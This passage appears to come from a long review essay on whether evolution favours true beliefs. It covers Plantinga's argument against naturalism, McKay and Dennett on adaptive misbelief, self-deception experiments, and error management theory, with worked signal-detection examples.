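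In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau tried to explain where these links come from with theories on which biological function determines what a mental state represents. Roughly, selection kept a state because of certain effects, and the state represents whatever had to be the case for it to have them. The state that makes hominids flee became common because tigers were there when they fled, so it represents tigers. On this view, the thorough swap of tigers and rabbits is impossible, because a state that plays the tiger role in everything Paul does is a belief about tigers.

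Plantinga rejects a related theory, which Fred Dretske proposed in 1988, because it implies that logically equivalent beliefs can't differ. This is a real difficulty, because a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but a student may believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles. However, Law needs only a link that makes some contents more likely than others, not a theory that identifies the content of every belief.

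Even if a functional theory is correct, it implies that truth sometimes explains a belief's usefulness, but not that three quarters of beliefs are true. Stich's toad snaps at BB pellets, which is a mistake if the state that makes it snap represents food, but not if it represents small moving things. Supporters of functional theories disagree about which it represents, and so about how often the toad is right. Selection can also preserve an alarm that is usually false, as Stich suspects of the rats' aversions.

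Plantinga also points out that an animal can flee predators using internal states that track them but aren't beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick agree, but add that nothing follows from this about animals whose actions do depend on beliefs. Similarly, most organisms live without wings, but most birds can't, because their ancestors came to depend on flight.

### From low probability to doubt

*Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt* separates the claim that R is improbable given N and E (the Probability Thesis) from the claim that this improbability is a reason to doubt R (the Defeater Thesis). Someone can accept the first and deny the second. According to Boudry and Vlerick, most contributors to the 2002 volume granted the low probability for the sake of argument.

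Plantinga supports the Defeater Thesis with analogies. Suppose you learn that your thermometer came from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes at least some instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, but without other information about the temperature, you wouldn't trust it. Or suppose you find something like a radio on a distant planet, and it produces English sentences about things you know nothing about. Once you realize you have no idea who made it or why, you should stop believing it.

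Fitelson and Sober reply that a belief's low probability given one piece of information is no reason to doubt it if we have other information. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it doesn't conclude that the deck is abnormal or that the card is something else. An unknown probability isn't a reason for doubt either. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, and nobody rejects relativity for that reason. In Plantinga's analogies, the thermometer's owner and the radio's finder have no other information. Fitelson and Sober say he never defends the assumption that the naturalist is in the same position.

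Plantinga answers that the naturalist can't use other information, because she would have to trust her faculties to get it. He cites the philosopher Thomas Reid, who said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Reid's point explains why nobody could restore trust in all of their faculties once they had lost it. It doesn't show that a low probability of those faculties being reliable is enough to destroy that trust.

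Plantinga's critics have a harder time with his example of a person who comes to believe that a demon created her to hold mostly false beliefs. She can't reassure herself by remembering how often she has been right, because the demon would have given her those memories. The naturalist is in this position only if mostly false beliefs would have produced the same apparent successes as true ones. If unreliable faculties would usually have led our ancestors to starve or fall off ledges, then success is evidence of reliability, and evolution is more like the deck of cards than the demon. The Defeater Thesis therefore requires both a low probability that our faculties are reliable and systematic errors that we can't detect, and the case of Paul is weakest on the second point.

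A naturalist who keeps her belief in R must still consider whether R is evidence against naturalism. If R has a probability of 0.41 on naturalism and 1 on theism, it multiplies the odds in favor of theism by about 2.4, which other evidence could easily outweigh. If its probability on naturalism were 10⁻⁵⁸, almost nothing could outweigh it. But Fitelson and Sober point out that one could formulate theism to make any observation certain, including the outcome of every quantum experiment. They also ask whether theism predicts that we would be quite reliable about practical matters and prone to systematic error elsewhere, as we in fact are.

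Among more recent critics, Neels argues in *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism* that Plantinga's views on other subjects restrict how he can interpret the probabilities, so the argument applies less widely than he says. Marques Segundo argues that even if a good model implied that reliable minds were improbable, biologists would treat this as a puzzle to solve, as they did with altruism. Altruism seemed to conflict with natural selection until biologists explained it by the benefits to relatives who share the same genes.

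### Doubting only abstract beliefs

Fitelson and Sober also question the step from doubting R to doubting everything. R is the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. Someone who stops believing that 90 percent of them are true may still believe that half are. That would be of little use if she couldn't tell which half, but she can sort beliefs by subject and trust some kinds more than others.

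A narrower version of the argument concerns only beliefs unconnected with survival. Plantinga accepts that if useful behavior did make true beliefs likely, this would apply to beliefs connected with survival, but not to philosophy or highly abstract science. People rarely need to prove Gödel's theorems, for example, in order to reproduce. Charles Darwin wrote in 1881 of a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from lower animals could be trusted. As Plantinga notes, the philosophers Evan Fales and Omar Mirza think Darwin was probably worried about religious and philosophical convictions, not everyday ones such as where the teapot is. If so, Darwin had reason to doubt naturalism too, since it is a philosophical belief.

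Boudry and Vlerick respond that scientific theories don't come from unaided minds. Scientists use instruments and mathematics, check one another's work and build on the work of earlier generations. Evolutionary theory contradicts the intuitive idea that each species has a fixed essence, so people must have been able to correct that intuition. This is a good reason to trust the theory of evolution but a weaker reason to trust naturalism, because studying fossils and genes doesn't test whether there is a God.

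The same doubt applies to Plantinga's alternative, because theism is also an abstract belief. He can say that a God who made us in his image would have given us reliable faculties. Fitelson and Sober note that this requires God to have intervened in evolution, because if God only set the process going, the probability that our faculties are reliable would be the same as without him. They add that theists, like naturalists, can't refute a doubt about all human reasoning without using human reasoning.

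## The case that some false beliefs are adaptations

Law argued that errors like Paul's belief about the tiger would usually be fatal. McKay and Dennett look instead for false beliefs that people actually hold and that selection might have favored. They call any false belief a misbelief, and ask whether each one comes from a belief-forming system that has broken down or one that is working normally.

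"The Evolution of Misbelief" (McKay and Dennett, 2009) compares misbeliefs with errors of sight. A short-sighted person sees a blurred world because of a defect in the eyes. But someone with perfect eyes sees a straight stick as bent when half of it is under water, because human vision doesn't correct for the way water bends light. Delusions usually resemble short sight. Two patients with dementia took their own reflections for strangers. One had trouble recognizing faces and the other couldn't make sense of mirrors. Other people have these problems without the delusion, so the researchers who studied the patients inferred that both had also lost some ability to reject implausible ideas. Ordinary errors, such as believing a skillful liar, are more like seeing the bent stick.

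Most errors of a normally working system are side effects that selection tolerates. McKay and Dennett count a false belief as an adaptation only if it meets three conditions. It must have been useful regularly, which rules out a mistake about a departure time that happens to keep a man off a doomed flight. It must be a real belief and not just a cautious way of acting. And the belief itself must help, not merely the system that produces it. A smoke detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms don't help the owner.

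Of the kinds of false belief that McKay and Dennett considered, the only one they accept as an adaptation is positive illusions, which are unrealistically favorable beliefs about oneself, one's future or the people one loves. They found too little evidence that religious beliefs or self-deception are adaptations. A bias toward the less harmful of two errors may affect only what people do, not what they believe. Delusions can be comforting, as when a musician who lost the use of his limbs in a car accident believed that the partner who had left him was still faithful, but comfort doesn't necessarily lead to reproductive success. Placebos work, according to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, because the body holds back defenses that use a lot of its resources until there are signs that help has arrived. Such signs were usually reliable in our ancestors' world, so selection favored responding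 to them, and the response to a sugar pill is a by-product.

### Positive illusions

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people typically overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. McKay and Dennett think illusions about other people may be even more useful. In one study, 95 percent of people rated their partners above the average partner in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humor. In another, 86 percent of parents credited their child with more good qualities than the average child has. Such beliefs could keep couples together and parents attentive.

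Most people can be better than average without anyone being mistaken. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average. McKay and Dennett reply that people also tend to rate themselves above average on traits that are distributed symmetrically. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ethan Zell and colleagues, covering 291 samples and more than 950,000 participants, found that people on average rated themselves about 0.78 standard deviations above their peers. The difference was larger for personality traits than for abilities. People with a larger difference also reported more satisfaction with life, with a correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

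Michael Dufner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about well-being in 2019, from 299 samples with about 127,000 people. People who overrated themselves were better adjusted, and overrating at one time predicted better adjustment later, which is some evidence that the overrating comes first. Strangers liked people who overrated themselves, but those who had known them longer did not value them more than they valued other people. People who exaggerated their competence seemed more capable to others but less kind.

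In many studies of whether people benefit from overrating themselves, researchers have difficulty separating the effect of the error from the effect of a high opinion of oneself. Suppose that people's ratings of their own ability correlate at 0.3 with their test scores, which is close to the average Zell and Krizan found in 2014. Suppose also that thinking well of themselves makes people happier, whether or not they are right, and that self-ratings correlate at 0.5 with happiness. If researchers measure exaggeration by subtracting the standardized test score from the standardized self-rating, they will find that it correlates at about 0.30 with happiness, even though the error itself has no effect on happiness in this example.

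In a 2019 analysis, Sarah Humberg and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rating oneself favorably from the effect of exaggerating one's ability. They used data from five studies, in which 2,823 participants rated themselves and took objective tests of reasoning or vocabulary. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how favorable the self-rating was, not how far it exceeded the person's ability. They found some specific effects of exaggeration, but the results were generally evidence against both the idea that slight exaggeration is best and the idea that accurate self-knowledge is best.

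McKay and Dennett also cite evidence about health. Among gay men diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s, those who realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who didn't accept it. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis and number of symptoms, but some men may have sensed a decline that these measures missed. In a commentary, David Sloan Wilson and Steven Jay Lynn call the case for positive illusions weak. They cite a nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than those who were losing hope. Hope isn't necessarily a false belief, so this result doesn't test illusions directly. Millikan (2010) also questions whether positive illusions meet McKay and Dennett's conditions. Even if these illusions lengthen patients' lives or make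 people happier, we would need further evidence to show that they led our ancestors to have more descendants.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that deceit is common in animal communication, so selection favors the ability to detect it. He reasoned that this should in turn favor some self-deception, because someone who doesn't know that he is deceiving others won't give himself away.

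William von Hippel and Trivers developed the proposal in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A liar has to keep two stories in mind, suppress signs of nervousness and control his voice. A person who believes the false story avoids this effort. He may also face less punishment if others discover the truth, because people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. In von Hippel and Trivers's account, a person can deceive himself without first knowing the truth, by stopping his search for information once he likes what he has found or by remembering the flattering parts better.

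The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen objects that someone who believes his own lie about where the food is can't go and eat it. The objection is strong for beliefs that guide everyday action, but weaker for beliefs about one's own talent or generosity, where a moderate error may do little harm. People are also poor lie detectors. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in 2006 that, on average, people classify statements as lies or truths correctly 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If our ancestors did no better, liars had little to gain by deceiving themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers think that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies, since the judges usually can't question the speaker and the liar has little to lose.

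Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the proposal with 288 participants, who took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well. Before any meetings, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, and earned more on average if they reported their true estimate. Since half were in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged about 50 percent. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 percent, and the others 57.8 percent.

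The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and lost significance when the researchers left out one participant who had given a probability of 5 percent. They repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new participants and found a larger difference, 60.8 percent against 54.4. Expecting to persuade others therefore seems to raise confidence, but participants who didn't expect to were overconfident too.

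The researchers also tested whether confidence persuades. They showed each would-be persuader a colored ball, which had a 75 percent chance of being black for someone in the top two and a 25 percent chance for anyone else. Participants knew these odds, so a black ball raised their confidence, but among people who had performed equally well, chance decided who saw one. Each persuader then met four employers in turn and stated, in one sentence, the probability of being in the top two. The employers had a financial incentive to judge correctly. At a given level of performance, the black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.7 percentage points. Persuaders' private confidence still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the stated probability, so employers may also have responded to voice or expression. In a version where employers first read a short tutorial on spotting lies,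 confidence seemed to have no effect, but a randomization failure made that result hard to interpret.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment that paid participants either to judge their own test performance accurately or to convince others that they had done well. Those who expected to have to persuade others overestimated themselves more. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to produce good news. Their greater confidence made them more persuasive.

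Outside the laboratory, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more strongly in their side's position and in facts that supported it. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the payment for accuracy was ten times higher. These beliefs were probably sincere, but the debaters may have changed their minds because they learned more arguments for their own side while preparing.

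There is also some evidence against Trivers's proposal. McKay and his co-workers had strangers talk briefly and then play a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring self-deception. This finding, which McKay and Dennett call preliminary, suggests that self-deceivers may seem competent without seeming trustworthy.

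### Overconfidence in a contest

Overconfidence might also be an advantage when there is nobody to persuade. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler model two rivals who want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. Each claims it if he thinks he is stronger, but he is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate his rival's strength by e. An overconfident individual also overestimates his own strength by a fixed amount.

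We can find when a little overconfidence spreads by asking when it changes what someone does against an unbiased rival. This happens only if the two seem almost equally strong to him, with the rival just ahead. He may in fact be stronger by almost e, but be overestimating his rival. An unbiased individual would hold back, whereas a slightly overconfident one claims the resource. The rival claims it too only if he has made the opposite error, which happens half the time, and then he loses the fight. The overconfident individual therefore gains r − c/2 on average. Alternatively, he may be weaker by slightly more than e and be underestimating his rival. Then the rival always claims the resource, and the overconfident individual loses the fight and c. If differences in strength are symmetrical, these two situations are equally common, so overconfidence pays when

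(r − c/2) − c > 0, that is, when r > 3c/2.

When a resource is worth 10 and a fight costs each side 4, the average gain of 8 in the favorable situation exceeds the loss of 4 in the unfavorable one. If the rivals judged each other's strength perfectly, a little overconfidence would only lead to fights with stronger opponents.

Johnson and Fowler interpret the added amount as a false belief about one's own strength. But the same rule describes someone who judges his strength correctly and claims the resource even when his rival seems slightly stronger. If a rival seemed about equal, an accurate individual who knew the size of his errors would conclude that he was as likely to be stronger by e as weaker by e. He would then make the calculation above and claim the resource under the same condition. The unbiased individual in the model instead ignores his uncertainty and acts on his best guess,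 as the Truth strategy does in the fitness-beats-truth theorem. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect bold behavior, but it doesn't show that boldness requires a false belief. In 2013, James Marshall and colleagues argued that explanations of this kind have to distinguish biased thinking from biased outcomes.

### Beliefs that other people reward

The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021) that people form some beliefs partly according to how others will treat them for holding them. A voter who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with everyone around her. She could pretend to agree, but if other people can often tell, it is safer to believe what she says. This explanation relies on the same reasoning as Trivers's.

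Wilson and Lynn think that McKay and Dennett underestimate how common adaptive false beliefs are. A culture may teach that its enemies lack compassion even for one another, which is false but makes people willing to fight. Children learn these useful fictions before they can judge them, and adults punish those who doubt them. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, replies that few if any misbeliefs people acquire from others are adaptations, and that most result from the limits of our learning mechanisms. Selection could favor a tendency to believe what one's group believes, since the group is often right, without favoring any of the group's false beliefs.

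Belief in a god who punishes wrongdoing is the most developed example. Johnson and Jesse Bering argue that once humans had language, witnesses could tell others about a cheat, so cheating became more dangerous. People who thought a god was watching would cheat less and so avoid punishment by their neighbors. To test whether thinking about God has this effect, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences that contained words such as "God" and "prophet". These people then gave more money to an anonymous stranger than a control group did. But secular words such as "civic" and "jury" had a similar effect, and Gomes and McCullough's preregistered replication in 2015 found no effect of the religious words. In another experiment, students cheated less on a computer task after hearing that someone had seen a ghost in the room. The experimenters didn't record whether the students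 believed in ghosts.

In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated how false beliefs might sustain cooperation. Each of 500 agents has three neighbors. An agent can cooperate with a neighbor, which helps the neighbor but lowers the agent's own payoff, or defect. It inherits possibly false beliefs about the payoffs and learns from experience how often its neighbors cooperate. It then takes whichever action seems better for itself. The real payoffs determine how likely the agent is to place an offspring when a nearby agent dies.

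When cooperating gave a neighbor about 4.3 times what the cooperator gave up, most agents evolved false beliefs about the payoffs that made cooperation seem the better choice, and none perceived the game correctly. When the ratio was only about 2.1, most agents perceived the game correctly and defected. At the higher ratio, an agent that began to perceive the true payoffs could gain for a while by exploiting its neighbors. But offspring settle next to their parents, so exploiters would soon be surrounded by other exploiters.

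Kaznatcheev and colleagues see this as support for interface theory, but the result may show selection for cooperation rather than for error. A theory by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak, which concerns only behavior, predicts that cooperation will spread in this kind of network if the benefit is more than three times the cost, and the simulation fits that prediction. An agent that perceived the payoffs correctly but also wanted its neighbors to do well could make the same choices. Kaznatcheev and colleagues allow that the inherited payoffs could represent an emotional bias, such as a dislike of inequality, and a person can dislike inequality without believing anything false.

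### What would show selection for falsity

McKay and Dennett agree with Millikan that "Falseness itself could not be the point". A mother who believes that her child is exceptionally clever will look after the child equally well whether the belief is true or false. They suggest that selection may have favored a tendency to hold certain beliefs regardless of the evidence, and that such a belief is a misbelief only when it happens to be false.

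To show that selection produced even this tendency, researchers would have to separate the false belief from what usually accompanies it. They could compare people who have the same opinion of themselves but different abilities. If the error helps, those who are wrong should benefit more than those who are right, but Humberg and colleagues mostly didn't find this. Researchers could also compare people who try equally hard. If an athlete who correctly puts her chances at 30 percent trains as hard as one who wrongly puts hers at 70 percent, and does equally well, then the benefit comes from motivation.

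Trivers's proposal predicts that someone who makes a confident claim without believing it will persuade fewer people than someone who makes the same claim sincerely, a difference that motivation can't explain. Schwardmann and van der Weele's results support this prediction, since private confidence helped people persuade employers even after they controlled for the number each person stated. But justified confidence would presumably have persuaded employers just as well.

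None of these experiments measured whether the tendency to self-deceive is inherited or increases the number of descendants. The psychologist David Dunning pointed out in reply to McKay and Dennett that if positive illusions are adaptations, they should be especially clear in tasks that affect survival and reproduction. McKay and Dennett acknowledged that nobody had compared tasks in this way.

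## Whether unequal costs of error distort belief or only action

McKay and Dennett thought that a bias toward the less harmful of two errors might affect only what people do. Some psychologists hold that it also affects what people believe. Both sides rely on signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to describe how well an observer can tell a radar signal from background noise.

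### Misses and false alarms

Suppose an antelope hears noises in the grass and can tell only how loud they are. Lion noises average 60 decibels and harmless noises average 50. Each kind follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 decibels. Because the curves overlap, an antelope that flees from every noise above some threshold will sometimes stay when there is a lion (a miss) and sometimes flee when there isn't (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

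The best threshold depends on how common lions are and how much each error costs. Write F for what the antelope loses by fleeing when there is no lion, and M for what it loses by staying instead of fleeing when there is one. It should flee from a noise x if

P(x | lion) / P(x | no lion) > [P(no lion) / P(lion)] × (F / M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often lions produce such a noise with how often harmless causes do. The condition for a water flea to grow spines in response to a cue has the same form.

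The physician Randolph Nesse applies this reasoning to the body's defenses. In his example, fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing always prevents the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 percent (100/10,000). Nesse (2018) concludes in *The smoke detector principle* that 99 percent of flights will be false alarms and that these are normal, just as we put up with a smoke detector that sometimes goes off without a fire.

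The table applies his costs to the antelope, assuming that one noise in 100 comes from a lion.

| When the antelope flees | Lions missed per 100,000 noises | False alarms per 100,000 noises | Average calories lost per noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| When a lion is more likely than not (above 66.5 decibels) | 903 | 48 | 90 |
| When the probability of a lion is above 1 percent (above 55 decibels) | 159 | 15,707 | 32 |
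| Always | 0 | 99,000 | 100 |

The second rule makes the fewest errors, but it misses nine lions out of ten. The third makes about 17 times as many errors as the second but loses about a third as many calories. Under the third rule, 95 percent of flights are false alarms. Nesse's figure of 99 percent is right for the quietest noise worth fleeing from, and the overall rate is lower because louder noises are more often lions. The antelope doesn't have to believe anything false to follow the third rule, since it can correctly put the probability of a lion at 2 percent and still run.

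Nesse thinks the same principle explains why doctors can often safely block coughing, fever or anxiety, since many of these responses are false alarms. He thinks it also explains why blocking them occasionally does great harm, as when doctors suppress a patient's cough after surgery and the patient develops pneumonia.

Better information reduces the need for false alarms. If lion noises averaged 65 decibels instead of 60, the antelope's miss and false-alarm rates at the best threshold would each fall from 16 percent to 7. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022) shows a similar effect in simulations. When misses cost more than false alarms, individuals acting alone or in small cooperative groups evolved a bias toward responding. Large cooperative groups did not, because they could detect most signals and ignore most noise without a bias.

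### Error management theory

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced error management theory in 2000 to explain how biases in human judgment can be adaptations rather than flaws. According to the theory, if one of two errors regularly did more harm to reproduction over evolutionary history, selection will have produced mechanisms that tend to make the other error, even if this increases the total number of errors. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extend this to fear of snakes, suspicion of strangers and overconfidence. They expect people to be fearful where missing a threat was the worse error, and hopeful where missing an opportunity was.

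In Haselton and Nettle's main example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If approaching a snake does 50 times as much harm as avoiding a stick, a person should avoid an object whenever the likelihood ratio of snake to stick exceeds 9/50, or 0.18. At that threshold, sticks look like the object over five times as often as snakes do. Haselton and Nettle describe this as a stick being over five times more likely than a snake, but a stick is actually 50 times more likely because sticks are also more common.

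The theory can also predict reluctance to believe. Suppose 40 percent of men would desert a woman after she has a child, and that she loses 30 if she trusts a deserter and 5 if she rejects a man who would have stayed. The formula then gives a threshold of (0.4/0.6) × (30/5) = 4, so she should trust a man only if his behavior is at least four times as common among men who stay as among deserters. Haselton and Buss reported that women underestimate men's commitment.

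These examples don't distinguish a belief from a policy. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so an antelope that runs from a 2 percent chance of a lion has adopted the belief that there is a lion. They also call a threshold unbiased only if it equals 1. If snakes were no more harmful than sticks, the best threshold in their example would be 9. A person who just took account of how rare snakes are would then count as biased against detecting them. The antelope's best threshold is 1, so it would count as unbiased, although 95 percent of its flights are false alarms.

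### Two explanations of the same behavior

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish biased behavior from biased belief. They call behavior biased if one kind of error is more frequent than the other, and belief biased if it departs systematically from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. A difference in harm between the two errors is enough to explain biased behavior, because an animal with perfectly accurate beliefs will make the less harmful error more often if it chooses the act with the highest expected payoff.

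The rule for fleeing shows why behavior can't reveal which kind of bias an animal has. We can rewrite it as

(odds of a lion given the noise) × (M / F) > 1.

With Nesse's figures, M is 9,900 and F is 100, so M / F is 99. An accurate antelope that hears a noise with a 2 percent chance of being a lion puts the odds at 1 to 49, and flees because those odds are above its cutoff of 1 to 99. Another antelope might multiply the odds by 99 before forming its belief. It would be 67 percent sure that the same noise was a lion, and would flee because a lion seemed more likely than not. Both antelopes flee from the same noises.

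The accurate antelope can also adapt more easily. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) considers how low energy reserves affect an animal's decision to flee. If a hungry antelope lost five times as much by leaving its food, it should flee only when the probability of a lion is above 5 percent. When hungry, the accurate antelope would raise its cutoff, while the other would have to become less convinced that there was a lion.

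If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act cost the same, a person who wants the highest payoff should act when acting is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If wrongly failing to act costs four times as much, the cutoff is 20 percent, and if it costs 19 times as much, the cutoff is 5 percent. A moderate difference in costs can therefore make behavior look as if it comes from a strongly distorted belief. McKay and Efferson add that people might also avoid the more harmful error because they exaggerate its harm, or because they are too ready to think they are in a situation where the costs differ. We can't tell from behavior alone which explanation is right.

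### When a distorted belief could still be better

McKay and Efferson think error management theory is a new claim, and not just a restatement of how to choose under uncertainty, if it means that selection distorted beliefs because something prevented accurate ones from evolving. Bayesian inference might require too much neural tissue, for example. If a belief is going to be wrong anyway, it is better for it to be wrong in the safer direction than in the other direction or at random.

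Suppose an animal always dodges an approaching object at the moment it estimates the object will arrive, and its estimates are sometimes 0.3 seconds too late. Dodging a little early wastes some effort, while dodging late leads to injury. If the animal could adjust its response without changing its estimate, it would do best to estimate the arrival time correctly and dodge 0.3 seconds before the estimated time. But if it can only dodge at the estimated time, selection can produce the same protection by making every estimate 0.3 seconds earlier.

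Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, defend error management on similar grounds, arguing that biases can be the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints. It is hard, though, to show that a particular constraint exists. McKay and Efferson consider whether one general-purpose system might handle many tasks, so that improving it at one makes it worse at another. But many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists of specialized modules, and selection could improve independent modules separately.

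The harm a distorted belief does also depends on how many decisions it affects. The psychologist Robert Kurzban illustrates this with a mouse that sees cheese across a trench. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of jumping across, the cheese is worth 2, and falling is worth −5. Jumping would lose 0.8 on average, so the mouse should stay. It could reach this decision by weighing the true probability against the payoffs, or by convincing itself that its chance is only 40 percent and jumping only when success seems more likely than not. Then a cat appears, and hiding gives the mouse a 50 percent chance of surviving. A mouse with the accurate belief jumps and has a 60 percent chance of surviving, while one that believes its chance is 40 percent hides.

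In *Mice Managing Mistakes*, Kurzban (2012) leaves open that animals sometimes distort their beliefs. For example, a mouse might gain from overestimating its chances of making a jump if other mice admire foolish risks. But he notes that the mouse could count its reputation among the benefits of jumping and still estimate its chances correctly.

In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Stephens modeled when selection favors true beliefs, in response to the better-safe-than-sorry argument, which Stich used to show that selection can favor inferences that are usually wrong. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had imagined a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives because it flees sooner. According to a summary of Stephens's paper in a comment on Leiter Reports, this error helps the animal if it applies only to predators, but not if it affects all the animal's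 perception of distance, because food would also look easier to reach than it is.

The same error could kill the animal at a trench, because if it can jump 7 feet and sees a 9-foot gap as 6 feet, it will jump and fall in. It could learn to correct for the error when it jumps, but if it also did so when judging its distance from predators, it would lose the advantage of fleeing sooner. A distorted belief is therefore most likely to be useful when it affects only one decision, or when it errs in the less harmful direction for every decision it affects.

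Selection can also favor animals that are wrong more often without biasing their beliefs in any direction. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, show that if all the animals judge the same proposition, and believing the truth is always better than believing its opposite, an animal that makes fewer errors of both kinds does better. But this may not hold if animals divide the world into different categories. Suppose flies pass a frog on 20 percent of occasions and BB pellets on 40 percent, and that eating a fly gains 1 and eating a pellet loses 2. A frog that believes only "fly or pellet" whenever either appears is never wrong, but it loses 0.6 on average if it always eats and gains nothing if it never does. A frog that tries to tell them apart, mistakes one for the other 10 percent of the time, and eats only what it takes to be a fly gains 0.1 on average, even though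 it has more false beliefs.

### Judgments of sexual interest

Error management theory is best known for its application to how men judge women's interest in them. Haselton and Buss argued that men who failed to notice a woman's interest lost a chance to have children, while men who approached an uninterested woman lost only a little time, so selection favored men who overestimated women's interest.

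In Antonia Abbey's 1982 experiment, a man and a woman who were strangers talked for five minutes while another man and woman secretly watched. Male observers rated the women as showing more sexual interest than female observers did. The observers weren't deciding whether to approach anyone, so their ratings measured belief separately from action. But the ratings don't show who was right. McKay and Efferson point out that men and women might also start with different assumptions because they have had different experiences, so both could be reasoning correctly from their own evidence.

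In a 2000 study of 289 people, Haselton and Buss found that men's overestimates of women's sexual interest largely disappeared when they judged their own sisters. Error management theory predicts this, since a man has no sexual opportunity to lose with his sister. But men may also know their sisters better than other women, or be reluctant to think of them as sexually interested in anyone.

In 2003, Haselton asked 102 women and 114 men about times when someone of the opposite sex had misjudged their sexual interest. Women reported more overestimates than underestimates, and men reported about equal numbers of each. This pattern could arise even if men and women were equally accurate, as long as women were interested in fewer of the people they met. Suppose everyone has a 10 percent chance of misjudging another person's interest. If a woman is interested in 10 of the 100 men she meets, on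 average nine will overestimate her interest and one will underestimate it. If a man is interested in 50 of the 100 women he meets, on average five will overestimate his interest and five will underestimate it.

Carin Perilloux and Kurzban raised a more basic objection in 2015. Studies that find men overestimate women's interest usually compare men's estimates with what women say about their own intentions. If women understate these intentions, the men's estimates may be right. The studies measured belief separately from action, but they had no independent measure of the women's actual intentions.

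### Approaching sounds and food aversions

The evidence about sounds is stronger because the experimenters know where the sounds are. John Neuhoff and his colleagues had people listen to loudspeakers moving on cables. A sound that grew louder seemed to approach faster than a matching sound that grew quieter seemed to recede. Listeners also judged the approaching sound to be closer than the receding one when both were equally far away. Haselton and Nettle explain this by the danger of preparing too late for an approaching predator or projectile.

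Listeners only had to report what they heard, not get out of the way, so the experiments measured judgment separately from action. They gave different distances for sounds that were equally far away, so their judgments can't all have been accurate. This is good evidence of a perceptual distortion. But it doesn't show that the distortion is better than an accurate estimate combined with an earlier response. Listeners who knew about the effect might also still believe the correct distance, just as people who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion believe that its lines are equally long.

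Food aversions like those Garcia produced in rats fit error management theory well as behavior, but they don't show what the animals believe. Vampire bats, which drink fresh blood from living animals, don't form such aversions. Haselton and Nettle take this as a sign that selection produced the bias only in species that needed it.

People can avoid a food without believing it is harmful. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that made them ill. When she offered it again, 21 percent chose it, compared with 67 percent of children who had the same treatment without the ice cream and 73 percent of those who had the ice cream without such treatment. Adults in a later study also developed aversions to foods they had eaten before chemotherapy, although they knew the drugs had made them ill.

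In a 1990 study by Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people watched an experimenter fill two containers with sugar from the same box. One label said "table sugar" and the other said "NOT sodium cyanide". People preferred the sugar from the first container. Haselton and Nettle cite this as an example of the bias they describe, but the participants had just seen that both containers held the same sugar, so the study is better evidence that caution can influence choices without changing beliefs.

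### Separating belief from action in an experiment

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effect of present costs from the effect of an evolved bias. In their model, and in an experiment that closely followed it, people choose between two options after receiving an unreliable private signal and seeing what others chose. When one error cost more than the other, participants made the less costly error more often. The researchers also used a prime, a cue meant to activate a supposed tendency to attribute ambiguous events to a person or other agent, but it had no detectable effect on choices.

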